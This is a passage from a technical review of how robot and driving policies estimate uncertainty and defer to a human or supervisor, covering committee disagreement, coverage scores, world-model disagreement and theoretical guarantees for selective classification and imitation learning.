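Disagreement and the vision-language coverage score contain partly different information, despite the low areas. Their rank correlation within tasks was only 0.25 to 0.27, so they would send quite different scenes to the supervisor. The outcomes were too noisy to determine which set of scenes was the better choice.

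### Changing the camera, the instruction or the arm

Keller and colleagues then altered the inputs to create larger differences within tasks. They trained new primary policies on all ten tasks, and supervisors whose training also included the same kinds of alteration. The within-task area rose to 0.40 for disagreement, 0.40 for the vision-language coverage score and 0.46 for the action-based coverage score. The action-based score's advantage of 0.06 over disagreement had a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.10.

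Referral helped most where the supervisor had learned to handle the change. With the wrist camera blacked out, the supervisor succeeded in 50% of attempts and the primary policy in none. With strongly reworded instructions, the supervisor succeeded in 58% and the primary policy in 13%. When an object hid most of the target, the supervisor did 9 percentage points worse than the primary policy, so referring every unfamiliar scene would have lowered the success rate in those cases.

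Some changes looked unfamiliar but did no harm, like the new billboard in the earlier driving example. Mild image noise made the wrist camera's features more novel but did not reduce success.

Other changes combined familiar elements in an unfamiliar way. The researchers gave the robot an instruction from another training task, about objects missing from the scene. Scores based on the instruction alone or the images alone did no better than chance, because each was familiar. Disagreement separated these scenes from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.97, and the action-based coverage score reached 1.00. Similarly, a self-driving car's training may have included green lights and police officers holding up a hand, but never both together.

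A false sensor reading was harder to detect. When the robot received a hand position that was wrong by 3 centimetres, disagreement reached only 0.62 and the vision-language coverage score reached 0.50. A coverage score based only on the robot's own state detected the error perfectly. Only eight of the 2,888 numbers behind the vision-language score describe the robot's state, so a change in them can easily go undetected.

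The coverage scores also required much less computation. On a graphics processor, scoring 500 scenes took 0.8 minutes with the vision-language features and 38.8 minutes with velocity-field disagreement, which also requires training another policy. The difference probably depends on the settings, since the reduced calculation by Römer and colleagues added only 32 milliseconds per decision.

In a repeat of the SAVE experiment, choosing demonstrations by coverage did about as well as choosing them by disagreement. Final success was 65.7% with vision-language coverage, 61.9% with velocity-field disagreement and 54.7% with random choice. Part of the gap between coverage and disagreement may come from repeated requests, because the method could request a demonstration that the policy already had. All 75 requests were for new demonstrations with coverage, compared with an average of 69 with disagreement.

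### Disagreement from a single set of weights

*Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to estimate uncertainty from a single policy. It treats the weights of the network's last layer as uncertain and calculates how much the final action would vary across plausible weights. This imitates a large committee whose members differ only in their last layer, without training any extra members.

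An earlier method, BayesDiff, was similar but underestimated the variation. A real committee member keeps the same weights at every step of generating an action, so its velocity errors tend to accumulate. BayesDiff treats the weights as independent of the point reached so far. Suppose, for simplicity, that each member's velocity has a constant error with variance σ². After T steps of length 1/T, the variance of the action is σ². If the errors were independent at each step, it would be T × σ²/T² = σ²/T, which is a tenth of the correct value with ten steps and a hundredth with a hundred. Taking more steps to calculate the action more precisely would therefore make the policy look more certain.

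Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues correct this by tracking how the action and the weights vary together. They also add features of the observation to the last layer, because features trained only to predict velocities may discard details that show a scene is unfamiliar. As instructions in simulated robot tasks became vaguer, success fell, but most scores based on the ordinary last layer barely changed. With the added features, all but one rose.

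On nine simulated tasks missing from the policy's training, the better version of the single-policy method detected failures with 79% accuracy. Its alarms came, on average, after 47% of the maximum episode length. On another set of simulated tasks, pairs of separately trained policies did better. The single-policy method is a reasonable substitute when a second policy would be impractical, but it doesn't always match a real committee.

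The method is also slow. With one large robot policy, each decision took 1.85 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, far too long for a moving car. The method is better suited to choosing demonstrations, where speed matters less. There it improved success by an average of 3.5 points over random choice, more than a two-policy committee did. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues did not test referral to an expert.

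### Disagreement about what happens next

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change after a sequence of actions. To warn an operator in time, a system could run a committee of world models and send an alert when their predictions differ.

In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested how well committee disagreement ranks prediction errors. Five predictors, which had different starting weights but shared a fixed image encoder, predicted the future of a simulated running robot. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the robot's actions came from a policy trained for the task. Under random actions it was 0.027, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to 0.080, so disagreement gave almost no indication of which predictions had larger errors.

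A follow-up experiment varied the starting situation and the planned actions separately. The correlation weakened as either became less familiar. Vakalis also found that the predicted futures were less varied than the real ones and closer to the training data. A car with this fault might predict an ordinary road beyond a dark signal, and a committee could easily agree about that road.

Adding a novelty score seems a natural remedy, and a mixture of disagreement and distance from the training data did slightly improve the ranking for these five predictors. But the same mixture made the ranking worse for two other kinds of world model:

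| World model | Disagreement | Distance from training data | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

The figures are rank correlations with prediction error. Disagreement clearly outperformed distance here, but coverage did at least as well as disagreement in the referral tests by Keller and colleagues. A coverage score can probably separate tasks with demonstrations from tasks without them more easily than it can rank individual predictions. Vakalis did not test whether deferring based on any of these scores improved the robot's performance.

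### Low disagreement after leaving the track

*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) used a committee of five policies to train a simulated racing car. Each policy had its own bootstrap sample and starting weights and learned from recordings of an expert program. A separate learner then drove the car and received a reward of +1 when the committee's disagreement was below a threshold and −1 when it was above. The threshold was the 98th percentile of disagreement on the expert's data.

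The reward relies on disagreement rising when the car enters unfamiliar conditions. One type of learner drew its actions from a Beta distribution, which keeps steering and throttle within their allowed range. During this learner's first 1,000 steps, disagreement often stayed below the threshold even when the car scored badly or went off the track. A deferral rule using the same disagreement score and threshold would have let the car keep driving itself at those moments.

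The learner had not yet been trained to seek agreement, since its first update came only after 2,048 steps. But the formula for the score may be partly responsible. For an action a and a matrix Σ that holds the variances and covariances of the committee's proposals, it is

u = aᵀΣa.

If only steering matters, the score is the committee's steering variance multiplied by the square of the learner's own steering value, a. With a variance of 0.04, the score is 0.04 when the learner steers fully to one side (a = 1) but only 0.0016 when it steers gently (a = 0.2), although the committee disagrees equally in both cases. A car that drifts off the road with its wheel nearly straight can therefore get a low score even when the committee disagrees strongly. The other type of learner often proposed values beyond the allowed range, and its scores crossed the threshold more often. A deferral rule should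 use the variance itself, which does not shrink when the car steers gently.

Training on this reward was also unstable. With 20 demonstrations, the best learner averaged 802 points at its peak but 218 at the end of training. Larger committees did not prevent such declines. Petrazzini and Antonelo trained each configuration once, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

### Programs in place of people

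No person took over from a policy in any of these experiments. People contributed through recorded demonstrations, such as those used to train some of the policies that Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues tested. Römer and colleagues used a real robot, but they measured whether an alarm predicted failure, not whether anyone could act on it. The closest tests with real people are still those of Kelly and colleagues, with drivers, and Biré and colleagues, with a game player. Neither tested a driver relying on a committee to call for help on a real road.

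The substitutes make deferral easier than it would be with a human operator. Keller and colleagues' supervisor starts each task from the beginning, so it never has to deal with a bowl that the first policy tipped over. Danesh and colleagues' experts can take over midway, but they respond immediately and for a fixed penalty. In the mazes and games, the experts have also trained on the tasks that are new to the novice, whereas an operator may be seeing a junction for the first time too.

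## When agreement comes with a guarantee

Agreement among a few trained models is only evidence that their answer is right. Agreement among all the hypotheses in the version space is proof, provided that the labels contain no errors and the correct hypothesis belongs to the model class. The proof has three steps:

1. The correct hypothesis fits every label seen so far, so it is in the version space.
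2. If every hypothesis in the version space gives the same answer for an input x, the correct one gives that answer too.
3. The shared answer is therefore correct.

Like the earlier equality between disagreement and error, this holds wherever x came from, as long as the right answer for each input stays the same.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) calls the resulting method the consistent selective strategy. The learner answers wherever the whole version space agrees and abstains everywhere else. In the braking example, the driver's threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the car defers in that range and acts on its own outside it.

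They also prove that no other strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more often. If two hypotheses in the version space disagree on an input, either could be the true one, so any answer would be wrong in one of the two cases.

### Why ten members are not enough

A small committee can agree by chance even when other hypotheses in the version space, possibly including the correct one, give a different answer. In the braking example, suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 and members are drawn uniformly at random from the version space. When k members agree, their answer is wrong with probability 1/(k + 2). This probability is 14% for five members and 8% for ten, and it takes 32 members to get below the 3% threshold from the earlier cost example.

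Two well-chosen members would do better than any number of random ones. If one has its threshold at 0.4 and the other at 0.6, they agree only where the whole version space agrees. For most models, nobody knows which hypotheses are the extreme ones, but El-Yaniv and Wiener give an exact test that works without identifying them. The learner adds x to the training set with one label and looks for a hypothesis that fits every example, then does the same with the other label. If both searches succeed, the version space is divided on x and the learner abstains. Both searches are fast for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

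The same test makes the guarantee useless for a large neural network. A network big enough to memorise its training set can usually fit one more example with either label, so the learner would abstain on almost every new input. When a deep ensemble agrees on such an input, it is because training led its members to similar solutions, even though the data are consistent with either label. Those solutions can all be wrong, as the earlier examples of shortcuts showed.

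### How often the learner must abstain

For a finite class of |F| hypotheses and m labelled examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the learner abstains on at most a share

(|F| × ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m

of inputs. With 100 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, that is 7.2% after 1,000 examples and 0.7% after 10,000. An ordinary learner that always answers has an error bound of (ln |F| + ln(1/δ))/m, or 0.8% after 1,000 examples. Certainty is expensive because the abstention bound grows with the number of hypotheses, and the error bound only with its logarithm. For some classes, no strategy with zero errors can do much better.

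With infinitely many hypotheses, the result depends on the distribution of the inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener show this with linear classifiers:

- If the inputs come from a fixed number of Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, the abstention rate falls roughly as (ln m)^(d²)/m. Ignoring constants, the bound for d = 2 is 3.6% after a million examples.
- If the inputs lie on two facing arcs with the boundary running between them, the learner abstains on every new input, however many examples it has seen. Each new point on an arc bulges out slightly beyond the straight line joining its labelled neighbours, so some boundary that fits all the labels can still cut it off.

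An ordinary linear classifier would soon be accurate on the arcs, so abstaining there is unnecessary. Even the favourable result gets much worse with more dimensions. For d = 10, again ignoring constants, the bound gives no information until m reaches about 10²⁸¹. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but a camera image has many more than ten dimensions.

These rates also assume that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data. If the inputs shift, the guarantee of zero errors still holds, but the policy is no longer guaranteed to call a person only rarely, so a car in a new city might have to defer constantly.

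"Knows what it knows" learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, makes no assumption about how inputs are generated. They arrive one at a time in any order, and the learner must either answer accurately or output "I don't know", in which case it sees the label. This suits a policy whose actions determine its next inputs. With a finite hypothesis class F and no noise, each label the learner sees eliminates at least one hypothesis, so it outputs "I don't know" at most |F| − 1 times. If the driver has one of 100 possible braking thresholds, the car asks for a label at most 99 times, even with the worst possible order of scenes.

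If the threshold can be any number, though, there is no limit on the number of questions. An adversary can keep choosing scenes inside the disputed interval, and each label shrinks the interval without closing it. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) note in *Beyond Perturbations* that even a class as simple as intervals on a line cannot be learned in this setting. A neural network with a million 16-bit weights belongs to a finite class, but the limit is about 2^16,000,000 questions.

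Noise changes what agreement can guarantee. If the driver sometimes brakes by mistake, the version space may be empty because no hypothesis fits every label. A learner can instead keep all the hypotheses whose training error is close to the lowest. El-Yaniv and Wiener show in *Agnostic Selective Classification* that such a learner can match the best hypothesis in the class if it is free to abstain. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, require this match on every input the learner answers. But the best hypothesis in the class can still be wrong, for instance when the driver stops for a siren that the camera doesn't record. The strategy also requires finding the hypothesis with the lowest error on noisy data, which is computationally hard in general.

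### Test inputs chosen by an adversary

Goldwasser and colleagues look for a compromise. They allow a few errors, and in return the learner rarely abstains on familiar inputs, while the test inputs can come from anywhere. The learner needs a batch of unlabelled test inputs in advance. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled data.
2. Search the class for a classifier c that agrees with h on the training data but differs from it on as many of the unlabelled test inputs as possible.
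3. Abstain on every input where c and h differ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remaining inputs until no such c differs from h on more than a share ε of the test inputs.

This works because the correct classifier is one of the candidates for c. It agrees with h on all the training data, so if h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, the search could have picked the correct classifier and would have continued. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never rejects a training input, so it rejects few new inputs of the same kind.

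D-BAT, which trains a second network to differ from the first on unlabelled inputs, resembles step 2. But Rejectron's proof depends on searching the whole class for the most damaging alternative.

Suppose the car's classifier drives through dark traffic signals, and its unlabelled footage comes from a city with a power cut. Some other classifier fits all the demonstrations but stops at dark signals. If dark signals make up a large enough share of the footage, the search finds such a classifier and the car starts to defer. A single dark signal in a day of driving is too small a share to make the car defer. The learner needs the batch of unlabelled footage because, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, an adversary who finds one mistake can repeat it indefinitely, and a learner that never sees the test inputs can't detect this.

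Let d now be the VC dimension, and suppose there are n labelled training inputs and n unlabelled test inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron abstains on at most a share ε* of familiar inputs and makes mistakes on at most 2ε* of the new ones, where

ε* = √(8d × ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, ε* is about 0.10, so the limits are 10% and 20%. With a VC dimension of a million, reducing ε* to 0.01 takes about 2.3 trillion labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some classes no learner can avoid the square root.

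The 2ε* is also a share of all new inputs, including those on which the learner abstains. If the car deferred on 90% of scenes in the new city and made mistakes on 2% of all scenes, it would be wrong in one of every five scenes it handled alone. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because it sets no fixed limit on abstention in the new city. If the new scenes don't overlap with the old ones at all, the car may defer on all of the new ones.

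The right action for a given input must also stay the same, so the guarantee does not cover ice, and some classifier in the class must be exactly right. If the best one is wrong on a share η of inputs, no learner can guarantee errors plus abstentions below the order of √η, so drivers who are wrong 1% of the time could push the total to around 10%. A large neural network would cause a more basic problem. Step 2 could probably find a network that fits the demonstrations but differs from h on almost every test input, and the car would then defer almost everywhere it had not already driven.

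### An imitator that never stops learning

Most theory about imitation assumes that the task restarts after each episode. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) removes that assumption. Its imitator runs without resets and can let the demonstrator act instead at any step.

The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each. It updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it does the following:

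1. Rank the models by their current weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
2. For each action, take the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability, and use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator.

Suppose four models have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and α is 0.05. The imitator keeps the first three and drops the last, since 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. Behind a delivery van, the three models give waiting probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and overtaking probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The lowest values are 0.5 for waiting and 0.3 for overtaking, which add up to 0.8, so the imitator asks with probability 0.2. If all three models gave 0.5 to each action, it would never ask. It would wait half the time and overtake the other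 half, as the recorded drivers did.

If the true demonstrator is among the kept models, the imitator can't take any action on its own more often than the demonstrator would, so it never does something the demonstrator would never do. A smaller α makes the true demonstrator less likely to drop out, and by a standard inequality for martingales, the chance that it ever does is at most α divided by its prior weight.

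Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking converges to zero "in mean cube", meaning that the expected value of its cube goes to zero. The total number of questions can still be infinite. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would meet this condition and produce about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

Their main result is an upper limit on the probability, under the imitator, of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout. They also bound the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, which gives a sense of how strong such limits can be. If the divergence over the whole run is K nats, an event with probability p under the demonstrator has a probability of at most (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p) under the imitator, by a general inequality. With K = 1, a crash that has a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator could still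 have a probability of up to 12% under the imitator. Reducing that limit to 6% requires a demonstrator who crashes once in a trillion runs. Such a limit is therefore reassuring only for events that the demonstrator almost never causes.

In the toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. There are 531,441 possible models of the agent, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. Only three in eight steps involve a client, so it asked for help on about 4% of the requests that needed a decision. If the models started with equal weights, the chance of ever dropping the right one was at most about 5 in a billion.

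The theory requires the demonstrator's true policy to be on its list of candidate policies. This assumption is plausible if the list is very broad, such as every program that runs in linear time, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of length. But a list that broad makes the method impractical. If the demonstrator's policy needs a 1,000-bit program, its prior weight is around 10⁻³⁰¹, and Cohen and colleagues suggest setting α a few orders of magnitude below that. The imitator would also have to update the weights of an astronomical number of programs. A deep ensemble replaces these programs with five or ten networks, and there is no reason to expect the demonstrator's true policy to be one of them.

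The imitator also has to observe everything the demonstrator responds to. If the driver brakes at 1% of green lights because of a siren the car doesn't record, the imitator will learn to brake at 1% of green lights, mostly the wrong ones.

### Counting mistakes and questions

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, allow the expert's labels to be noisy and count both the learner's mistakes and its questions. When there are two actions, the learner predicts how far the expert favours one over the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. It then calculates how much that prediction could change under any other function that fits the labels about as well. The learner asks the expert for a label if the change could bring the prediction to zero, where the preferred action switches.

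Suppose the learner predicts 0.4 in favour of braking. If other plausible functions differ by up to 0.5, one of them may favour carrying on, so the learner asks. If they differ by at most 0.3, they all favour braking, so it doesn't ask. In that case the unanimity argument applies, adjusted for noise, because the expert's true function is with high probability among the plausible ones and so also favours braking.

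How many questions this takes depends on the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs on which the learner can keep being surprised. Each new input must allow a function that was close to the truth on all the earlier inputs to be far from it on this one. For linear functions the eluder dimension is about the number of weights, and for a finite class it is at most |F| − 1. If the expert always favours one action by more than a margin ε, then up to constants and logarithms,

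total regret ≤ ln |F|/ε, and questions ≤ (eluder dimension) × ln |F|/ε²,

where regret is the number of extra mistakes compared with always choosing the expert's preferred action. Neither limit grows with the number of rounds, except through logarithms. Halving the margin doubles the first and quadruples the second.

Sekhari and colleagues also show that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. They describe a class of 1,000 functions for which any learner that asks fewer than 1,000 questions over a million rounds can have a regret of at least 1,000.

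The method also extends to policies that act over H steps. The expert then needs a clear preference only in the states that its own best policy would visit, which is realistic for a human driver who is unsure what to do in a skid. Asking the expert is much more valuable when the expert is noisy. In one constructed task, any method that learns only from recordings needs on the order of 2^H of them, or about a million for H = 20.

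In Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm, the learner carries out its own action and asks for a label afterwards, so it doesn't hand over control. A car could defer whenever the algorithm would ask for a label. But the guarantee limits total lost reward, and a small total can include one very bad mistake. The guarantee also assumes that the expert's preferences belong to a known class with a small eluder dimension, and the learner has to search that class for the plausible function that differs most from its own. When Sekhari and colleagues ran the method with neural networks on cart-pole, it performed as well as methods that ask at every step, while asking far fewer questions. That is encouraging, but a large driving policy can't rely on the assumption or do the search exactly.

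### Disagreement among nearly optimal policies

A policy can also learn from records of what happened after each decision, without anyone labelling the right action. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, study choices between two treatments, where the data show the outcome of the treatment each patient received but not of the other one. If the policy abstains, it earns the average of the two expected outcomes plus a small bonus p. Their method has four steps:

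1. On half of the data, find the policy with the best estimated value.
2. Keep all the policies whose estimated value is close to it.
3. Make a version of each that abstains wherever it disagrees with the best policy.
4. On the other half of the data, choose the version with the highest value, bonus included.

Step 4 picks the one disagreement most worth abstaining on, rather than requiring all the good policies to agree, so the method can avoid the near-constant abstention of the consistent selective strategy.

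With n records and policies of VC dimension d, the shortfall against the best policy that never abstains is at most of the order

(d × ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/(p × n × κ²).

Here κ is the lowest probability with which either treatment occurs for any kind of patient. Ignoring the logarithm, four times as much data cuts the limit to a quarter, whereas without the bonus it would only halve the limit. The limit depends heavily on the bonus, since reducing p from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the limit ten times as large. With the bonus, abstaining also counts as slightly better than a coin toss, but a real expert may be much better than that, or worse.

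Sawarni and colleagues connect the bonus to distribution shift. Suppose the outcomes once the policy is in use can differ from those in the data by up to α, measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If abstaining means choosing a treatment at random, then choosing the policy with the best worst-case value is the same as using a bonus of α/2. This result covers treatments that have become less effective, but not new kinds of patient.

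They also tested a version that falls back on an existing policy wherever it abstains. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, it kept the rate of harmful replacements at or below 5%. With at least 1,000 records, it improved on the existing policy more often than the alternatives did, but with 500 or fewer, a simpler method did better.

Driving records violate the assumption about κ. Careful drivers almost never run red lights, so the data contain no outcomes for doing so, which makes κ zero and the bound infinite. The method also assumes that nothing outside the records influenced both the decision and the outcome, and the siren example again violates this. Sawarni and colleagues also leave open how to run the algorithm efficiently even for decision trees, where nearly optimal policies are much easier to list than for neural networks.
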